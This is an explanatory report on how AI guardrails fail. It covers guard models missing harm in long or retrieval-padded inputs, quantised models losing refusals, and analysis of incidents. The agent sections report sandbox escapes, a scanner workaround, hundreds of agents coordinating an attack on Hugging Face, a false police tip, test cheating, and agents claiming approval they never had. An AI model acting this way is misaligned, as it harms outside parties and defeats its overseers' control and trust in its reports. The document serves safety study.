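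The ratios are also hard to compare because each depends on what counts as one step in its variable. A ratio of 1.04 per additional message would roughly double the odds in 20 messages, but the same ratio per tenfold increase in length would barely change them. Johnson and Huo give the full specification in a supplement.

Causation may also run the other way, with a conversation's content making it longer. Moore and colleagues found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Everyone in the collection had reported harm, so it contains no long conversations from people who came away unharmed and cannot be used to estimate how often long conversations go wrong. Nineteen people is also a very small sample for estimating how much users differ.

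The effect of a conversation's length on factual accuracy seems to depend on its content. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen2.5, became less accurate as conversations grew longer, but only when they contained misleading content. Another model, Phi-4, became more accurate with length. Content is probably the larger part of the problem, but limiting length could still help by giving harmful content less time to build up.

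### Harmful text in a long document

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested the effect of length on guard models separately from content, by surrounding short texts already labelled safe or unsafe with harmless passages from Wikipedia. Across 15 guard models, average recall (the share of unsafe texts that a model flags) fell from 73% at about 250 words to 23% at about 32,000. The average counts two of the models twice, once at a strict setting and once at a loose one.

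The extra text mainly made the guard models miss more harmful texts. They passed safe texts almost as well as before. Recall fell from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and from 86% to almost zero for WildGuard-7B, partly because many of WildGuard's answers no longer followed the required format.

To test whether length alone caused the drop in recall, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the unsafe text. Recall fell by 18 percentage points, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, because the harmful part was a small fraction of the guard model's input. A 200-word passage makes up 80% of a 250-word text but only 0.6% of a 32,000-word one.

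Internal measurements of the six guard models the researchers examined are consistent with these results. The extra text cut the harmful part's share of the models' attention by a factor of three to five and narrowed the gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe". Recall rose from 48% to 70% when the researchers restricted the models to the harmful part, and fell to 24% when they restricted them to the same amount of random filler instead.

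The six guard models' average recall also fell when the filler was real chatbot conversations instead of Wikipedia text, from 69% to 27%. This test is close to a guard model reading a whole customer conversation, although the researchers still inserted the harmful text artificially.

Much of the loss is recoverable. Chen and colleagues split long texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the text's length, and had the guard model check each piece. They treated the whole text as unsafe if the model flagged any piece. On their main test, the six guard models' average score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 65 to 82.

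Checking in pieces uses more computing power and gives a guard model more chances to raise a false alarm. If a harmless text is split into 64 pieces and each independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the text has a 47% chance of being blocked. Because the guard model sees each piece without its context, it can find an openly harmful passage buried in a long conversation but may miss a request that is dangerous only in light of something the user wrote an hour earlier. OpenAI's summaries address that kind of request, so a product may need both methods.

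### Retrieved documents

Many products look up documents and add them to the user's request before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The telephone company's assistant might add five help pages about its location service to the customer's question about his ex-girlfriend's phone. If a guard model checks the combined text, the harmless help pages can change whether it flags the request.

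*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,795 harmful requests and five guard models: three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models set up to do the same job. It compared each guard's verdict on a request alone with its verdict on the same request plus five harmless Wikipedia passages.

| What the guard model checked | Verdicts that changed | Range across guard models | Changes from right to wrong |
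|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 10.9% | 3–24% | 72% |
| Chatbots' replies | 8.4% | 5–15% | 64% |

All of the requests were harmful, so the researchers knew which verdicts on them were correct. For replies, the 64% comes from 150 changed verdicts that they checked by hand. Some changes corrected an earlier mistake, but most made the guard model less accurate.

One passage caused most of the changes, and further passages usually added few. For one of the OpenAI models checking replies, the share of changed verdicts rose only from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight. She and her colleagues infer that length is unlikely to be the main cause. Dilution could still be a cause, because the first passage reduces the request's share of the text far more than later ones do. Adding one 170-word passage to a 20-word request cuts that share from 100% to about 11%, and four more passages cut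 it by only about 8 points more.

Giving the OpenAI models more time to reason and using a prompt to make the guard models aware of the added context each helped only marginally. A deployer can avoid the problem for requests by having the guard model read the user's message before the software adds anything. Something else would then have to check the documents for prompt injection.

### When the facts change

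A guard model sometimes needs more text to judge an action correctly. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) presents 24 cases in which a change in the facts makes a normally cautious action harmful. In one, a program is writing a lot of data to a company's file server during the nightly backup compression. Logging the activity and waiting for a member of staff is a sensible response. Then a monitor shows that the program has changed over 4,000 files in 90 seconds and is making them unreadable, as ransomware does. Waiting is now dangerous, and the right response is to stop the program at once.

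Choi and Kwon gave the harmful action in each case to four guards. Three received only the proposed action, such as "log and wait", while the fourth also received the current facts.

| Guard | Harmful actions caught | Correct actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Word-pattern filter, action only | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Llama Guard 4, action only | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Model with a fixed policy, action only | 0 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
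| Model shown the action and the facts | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The zeros are not surprising, since nothing in the words "log and wait" is harmful. The guard with a fixed policy was worse than no guard in these cases, because it also blocked six of the actions that would have prevented harm. Choi and Kwon call the perfect score an upper bound because they gave the guard that achieved it the facts that made the action dangerous. In a real product, somebody has to connect the guard to the right monitor, and the monitor has to be accurate. The cases show what a guard cannot detect without those facts, but not how often such situations occur.

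The main model can make the same mistake even when it has the facts. In a separate test with 351 scenarios, Choi and Kwon looked at cases where a model had chosen the safe action and new information then made that action harmful. On average, 12 models stuck with their original choice 32% of the time, compared with 15% on ordinary common-sense questions. When the researchers questioned three of the models about 320 such failures, the models correctly predicted the harm in 85% of them.

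Some of this stubbornness may be reasonable caution. In seven of the models, the rate rose from 25% to 44% when the instructions described the new information as unverified. A model that acts on every alarming update would be easy to manipulate with a false one, so deployers need a way to show a model which updates are trustworthy.

### Compressed copies

Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run or small enough for a phone. The usual method, quantisation, stores each of the model's numbers less precisely. A 4-bit copy rounds each number to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space. The copy may write almost as well as the original, but it does not necessarily refuse the same requests.

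*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, a standard measure of writing quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points, so a company that checked only answer quality would have approved it.

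Compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, down from 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction, continuing harmfully 24.2% of the time once a reply had begun to comply, up from 18.0%. A third model showed no clear change.

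Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors produced an average shift close to zero, while reversing their sign reversed the shift. The effect therefore depends on the specific errors in each copy, and the number of bits does not predict it. One popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not noticeably change Llama or Qwen, and Kadadekar also found only small changes in refusals with it. Even so, a deployer has to compare each copy with its original.

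The choice of model can affect refusal rates more than compression does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that five uncompressed models refused between 10% and 75% of harmful medical requests, a wider gap than compression caused in any of them. The largest absolute drop in refusals it highlights is from 37.3% to 30.7%, in a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B.

Deployers can also compress a model's working memory, called the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far and grows as a conversation gets longer. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how often models refused 520 harmful requests at different levels of compression. Four of them show how differently models can respond:

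| Model | Uncompressed | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |

Refusals can drop sharply from one quantization level to the next, so a good result at 4 bits may not hold at 3. Individual verdicts can also change while the average stays stable. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15% of the requests it had previously refused, but it refused almost as many that it had previously answered. Some of these changes are noise. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts without clearly changing the overall rate.

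### One model in several products

Researchers usually test commercial models through the API, the interface for programmers, where tests are easy to automate. Most people use an app, where the company may add a system prompt, filters and other features. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on tests of ability, social bias and flattery. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

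The gap can be much larger in sensitive conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations, each with 20 replies from ChatGPT. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through API versions OpenAI provides for evaluating the app's behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the app, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often.

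GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app than through the API, so the guardrails companies add to apps don't necessarily make them safer. Kirgis and colleagues assume that the underlying models were identical, which outsiders cannot confirm. Their two human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results were the same whichever grader they used.

A chatbot's advice can also change when the user speaks instead of typing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok an account from someone who had been hurt in a quarrel, 30 times in each setting. Every model advised medical care all 30 times in both its text app and the API. In the voice apps, Claude and Gemini each did so 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times.

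Voice replies are often shorter, which explains some but not all of the omissions. GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its written ones, with medians of 113 and 118 words, but nine of 30 still left out the advice. Through the API, none of the models asked whether the user was safe, although Claude asked in more than 20 of 30 replies in each of its apps. The apps and the API used different versions of the models, so the product settings may not be the only cause.

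Testing the finished product avoids many of these problems, but the results can go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API version twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Developers can change a model without changing its name, so a deployer may be relying on a safety test of a model that is no longer in the product.

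## How do guardrails fail when a model acts on its own?

An agent can do harm before anyone reads what it has written. Suppose the telephone company turns its support assistant into an agent and asks it to clear a backlog of 4,000 complaints. The agent is allowed to change a complaint's category and to close any complaint categorized as "resolved". If it moves all 4,000 into that category and closes them, it clears the backlog without helping any customers. Each step is allowed, so a guardrail that checks steps one at a time would find nothing wrong.

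Agents also run into obstacles that a chatbot rarely meets, such as a missing file, an expired password or a blocked website. A chatbot that can't help usually tells the user, but an agent with hours of working time left can look for another way, and sometimes it gets around a guardrail in the process.

### Small risks over thousands of steps

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to an agent's steps, because a long task repeats a small risk many times even if nobody is attacking. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 steps is about 63%.

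In a real task, the risk at each step depends on earlier steps. Most steps are routine and carry almost no risk, but a step just after the agent hits a barrier may carry a lot. The agent's earlier reasoning also stays in the text it works from, so a workaround started at one step tends to continue at the next.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, it takes one per 1,000 steps on average. When every step carries the same independent risk, about 63% of 1,000-step tasks include at least one harmful action. When 1% of tasks carry all the risk, at 10% per step, the average is the same, but only about 1% of tasks go wrong, and each of those contains around 100 harmful actions.

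Separate runs can also fail together. Anthropic reviewed four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude attacked the same real company in four runs of the same test. The company shared a name with the test's fictional target. A business that runs thousands of copies of one agent might therefore see no failures for months and then many in one day.

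### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work unattended for very long periods. When it hit a barrier, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user.

In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model, a task that was also the subject of a public contest. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack. Under the contest's rules, entrants had to submit their work publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. The model put a document it had read ahead of its instructions, as happens in a prompt injection, though here nobody had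 planted the instruction to use GitHub.

In another case, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked it, the model found a workaround and told the user in its comments that the workaround was meant to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed these failures beforehand. The company found them because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. It then paused access. It gives no dates for the first misbehaviour or its discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took.

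Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models tended to lose track of them over long runs. The largest change was to monitor the trajectory, the whole sequence of actions an agent takes on a task. A check on single actions compares each one with what the agent is allowed to do, while the new monitor checks the sequence so far for signs that the model is getting around a limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if it was a false alarm. A monitor like this could stop the telephone company's agent after a few dozen complaints were marked "resolved" without anyone answering them.

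Trajectories are hard to check, though, because some run to millions of tokens and guard models miss much more in long texts than in short ones. Chen and colleagues got better results on long documents by splitting them into pieces, but splitting a trajectory would again keep the guard model from seeing the whole sequence of actions.

A monitor can also fail by relying on the agent's own account of events. In the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic later checked the record of that incident with a new monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor missed the incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

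OpenAI tested its own monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new guardrails caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It published no rates, and a model does not always act the same way when a situation is replayed. The low severity ratings may also be partly due to luck. In one miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it took effect.

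OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks of monitored internal use. When it published that report on 20 July, the company was finding out what its agents had done in an evaluation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it had turned off the filters it uses in products. The main guardrail left was the sandbox, which was supposed to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents.

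Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days to reconstruct what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents set up an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's own technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

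Much of the trouble began with tasks that were too hard or impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as each of the others. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer it let them work.

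The agents chose their target because of a mistaken belief. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same findings, reports that within about four hours the agents had a general way to produce the correct answer to any task. They believed, however, that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's scorer did not read those records, so the agents could have had perfect scores without attacking anyone.

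The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined anyway, partly because they generally tended to help other agents. If each of the 1,200 agents had joined independently with a probability of 0.1%, there would have been about one attacker.

OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, agents caused an outage, and investigators found that the agents had taken over the shared service they were using to communicate. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers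 responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant.

The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about other agent activity on 19 July, and on 20 July the company linked its agents to the break-in. Detection took nine days from when the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and almost eight weeks from the first sighting of a message board. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led to a quicker response.

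Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably, and they cannot rule out that it deliberately deceived them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

How well the incident predicts the behavior of products is less clear. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products. But an evaluation can involve tens of thousands of agents, so one hundredth of a high rate can still mean a number of break-ins. In this incident, only a few agents had to find a way through before hundreds followed.

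### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude met a limit and kept going when it should have stopped or asked. In different cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got data that required payment or an access token, and evaded limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than its earlier security incidents.

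The sensitive form seems to have been a tip to the police. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic had reason to look for such behaviour, because by April 2026 its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview had stated that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. On 30 July the company disclosed three of its four break-ins, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January and came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

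Since these incidents, Anthropic has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier designed to detect attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut detection time from months to seconds for the behaviour it recognises.

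### How often agents cheat

Incidents show what agents can do, but companies find and publish them too unevenly to calculate a rate. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without filing a report.

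The table gives the average share of runs that involved cheating for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude and Grok models come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
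| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each model had at least 125 runs, because there were 25 scenarios and five runs of each variant. If a model had exactly 125, 0.8% would be a single run, so the order of the two OpenAI models means little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios cannot explain why one cheated in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%. Training probably explains most of the difference, and the results for Google's three models suggest that one company's training can produce very different behavior. The setting may also affect how often models cheat, but these results can't rule that in or out because Gray Swan held the setting constant.

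In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so a deployer can reduce cheating considerably just by changing the prompt. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more when told not to. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, which is arguably worse.

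Cheating rates in tests are a poor guide to rates in ordinary work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and around 2% a severe case of overstating success. In some sessions, agents claimed approval they had never received. At these rates, a programmer who ran ten sessions a week would meet a severe case of each kind about every five weeks.

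### What was predictable?

By July 2026, it was predictable that a persistent model would sometimes bypass an obstacle. NIST, the US standards agency, had recorded three cases in which GPT-5 solved a security task by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 did. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

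Some conditions that raise the risk were also predictable. Longer runs give an agent more chances to misbehave, and an impossible task leaves it with no legitimate way to succeed. ExploitGym had already estimated that 30 to 40% of its targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI could have expected more trouble on those tasks before it launched tens of thousands of agents, but it measured the effect only afterwards.

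The particular actions were much harder to foresee. To predict the attack on Hugging Face, someone would have had to guess that the agents would build a message board, misunderstand how OpenAI scored them and look for clues at another company. The false police tip is just as odd. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a security exercise that seemed partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within its limits, though it has since added such a test. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic can therefore now estimate the rate of a failure it had not imagined a few months earlier.

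A deployer can prepare for workarounds without knowing which one an agent will find. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins by its models would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Giving agents a way to abort a task would also help. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

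## Can a failure be traced to one cause?

Anthropic believes that cutting off the internet would have prevented all four break-ins by Claude models, which would make the misconfigured network a cause. By the same reasoning, the model was also a cause, because newer models did serious harm less often than Mythos 5 in the simulation of Mythos 5's break-in.

Both claims rest on a counterfactual test. A factor is a cause of a failure if changing it alone would have prevented the failure or lowered the rate of such failures. The rate matters because replies are partly random. If a conversation goes wrong 3% of the time, repeating it once after a repair will probably give a safe answer even if the repair did nothing.

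### Why shares of blame need not add up

As an invented example, suppose a product has 40 failures per 100,000 conversations. Its developer can fix the training, its deployer can fix the deployment, or they can do both.

| Failures per 100,000 | Deployment unrepaired | Deployment repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Training unrepaired | 40 | 8 |
| Training repaired | 10 | 2 |

Of the 40 failures, the training repair alone prevents 30, the deployment repair alone prevents 32, and the two together prevent 38. The first two counts add up to 62, more than the total, because they overlap. If neither repair causes new failures, either repair alone would have prevented 24 of the failures, only the training repair would have prevented another 6, and only the deployment repair would have prevented another 8. The remaining 2 would have happened even with both repairs.

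The Shapley value, a method from game theory, splits the joint saving between the two repairs by averaging what each one saves over the possible orders of repair. If training is repaired first, that saves 30, and repairing deployment then saves 8. If deployment is repaired first, that saves 32, and repairing training then saves 6. The averages are 18 for training and 20 for deployment, which add up to the joint saving of 38.

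This method in effect splits the 24 shared failures equally, which is a reasonable convention, but the failures themselves don't require it. The shares also don't show how many failures the next repair will prevent. The deployment's share is 20 failures, but once the training is repaired, repairing the deployment prevents only 8.

Removing one cause of a failure sometimes doesn't prevent it, because another cause is enough to produce it. If a letter tells the telephone company's assistant to change an address in two separate places, the assistant may still make the change after either instruction is deleted. Neither instruction then counts as a cause under the counterfactual test, although deleting both would have prevented the failure. Investigators therefore need to test combinations of changes. The number of combinations doubles with each added factor, from eight with three factors to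 1,024 with ten.

### Changing the model and the prompt

*FIGS* (2026) provides real numbers for this kind of comparison. It measures how often models flatter or agree with users too readily (sycophancy) under a baseline prompt and a "factual" prompt. The table gives the failure rates for three models. Both figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and the baseline figure for GPT-6 Astra are calculated from the study's counts.

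| Model | Baseline prompt | Factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% |

Suppose a company uses Gemini with the baseline prompt. Switching to GPT-6 Astra would cut the failure rate by 37 percentage points, and changing the prompt would cut it by 57. Doing both would cut it by only 61. The Shapley shares of the combined reduction are about 21 points for the model and 41 for the prompt.

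Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. The prompt removed 87 to 89% of the failures in all three models, so its proportional effect hardly depended on the model. In points, however, its effect was much larger for Gemini than for GPT-6 Astra, which looks like an interaction between model and prompt. In the invented example, the training repair likewise removes 75% of the failures whether or not anyone has repaired the deployment.

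The factual prompt raised Gemini's failure rate from 5.5% to 41.8% on a second measure, calibrated validation, which concerns empathy. A company that measured only sycophancy would have missed this increase.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered ChatGPT's users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier model on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

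OpenAI says the restored version gave more balanced responses, which is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem. The part of the update responsible is harder to identify because OpenAI had combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data, after each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

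OpenAI published no experiment that tests this explanation. Such a test would have required training versions of the model with different changes left out, which is far more expensive than deleting a line from a prompt. OpenAI also gave no rates of sycophancy before the prompt change, after it, or after the rollback. It says the prompt change mitigated much of the harm, so a change in deployment can apparently reduce a fault that came from training.

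OpenAI's release process was also a cause by the counterfactual test. The company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the model, and OpenAI released it. If OpenAI had acted on the testers' concerns, the fault would not have reached the public.

ChatGPT was still sycophantic after the rollback of the April update, because the update had worsened a tendency that already existed. When Kirgis and colleagues later tested the app with simulated delusional users, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

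### Grok's posts about Hitler

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code around the model had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The company ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see its effect, and traced the behaviour to three lines that told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. xAI then removed the old code.

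An ablation applies the counterfactual test directly, so xAI's evidence is in principle stronger than OpenAI's. But xAI's explanation gives no failure rates with and without each line. Another line may also have contributed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that a few days earlier xAI had added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That line is not among the three that xAI blamed, and xAI does not say whether it tested that line.

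The timing makes it hard to tell whether the repair worked. Czopek reports that Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts. If the account on X switched models too, the instructions, the code and the model all changed within days of each other. Any of those changes might have helped stop the behaviour.

The company also said that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is plausible if it means only that the update left the model unchanged, but the model may still have contributed to the failure. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a model with better safety training might have been blunt without being antisemitic. Removing the lines from one model's instructions can't show how another model would have responded to them. xAI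 could have tested this by giving the same instructions and posts to several models.

Musk blamed more than one part of the system. PC Gamer quotes him attributing the behaviour to "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok. But in a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the large model on which Grok is built. A CNN reporter also got Grok to adopt a white nationalist tone, with some effort, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*. The model could evidently produce such text on request, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would do so without being asked.

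Grok 4 soon had a related fault. In one of the posts, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and the name became a meme. According to xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme. The fault required a model that would search instead of saying it had no surname, a search tool, and a web page with the wrong answer. Changing any one of these would have prevented the fault, and xAI chose to change the prompt.

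Another Grok 4 fault was its habit of consulting Musk's opinions. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the prompt and said a fix to the model was on the way. The company seems to have treated the prompt change as a quick remedy until it could make a lasting fix to the model.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. This was a quality failure, not a guardrail failure, but it raises the same problem of separating causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three product changes.

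| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April |

The bug came from an attempt to reduce computing costs. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

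Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints at first. Two unrelated experiments made this harder, and one of them hid the bug in most sessions. The company took over a week to find the cause. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop in performance on one test only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests.

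Developers who used the same models through the API were not affected, which is strong evidence that the fault lay in the product. It is less certain that the three changes explain everything users noticed. A 3% average drop on one test sounds small but can hide a large drop on some tasks. None of the three faults was active between the fix on 10 April and the new instruction on 16 April, so if they were the full explanation, complaints should have fallen in those six days and risen afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

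### How to investigate an incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other industries where investigators trace accidents through a chain of causes. They look for three kinds of factor:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, training method, system prompt and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools).
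- Contextual factors belong to the particular case, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many powers, or a web page with hidden instructions.
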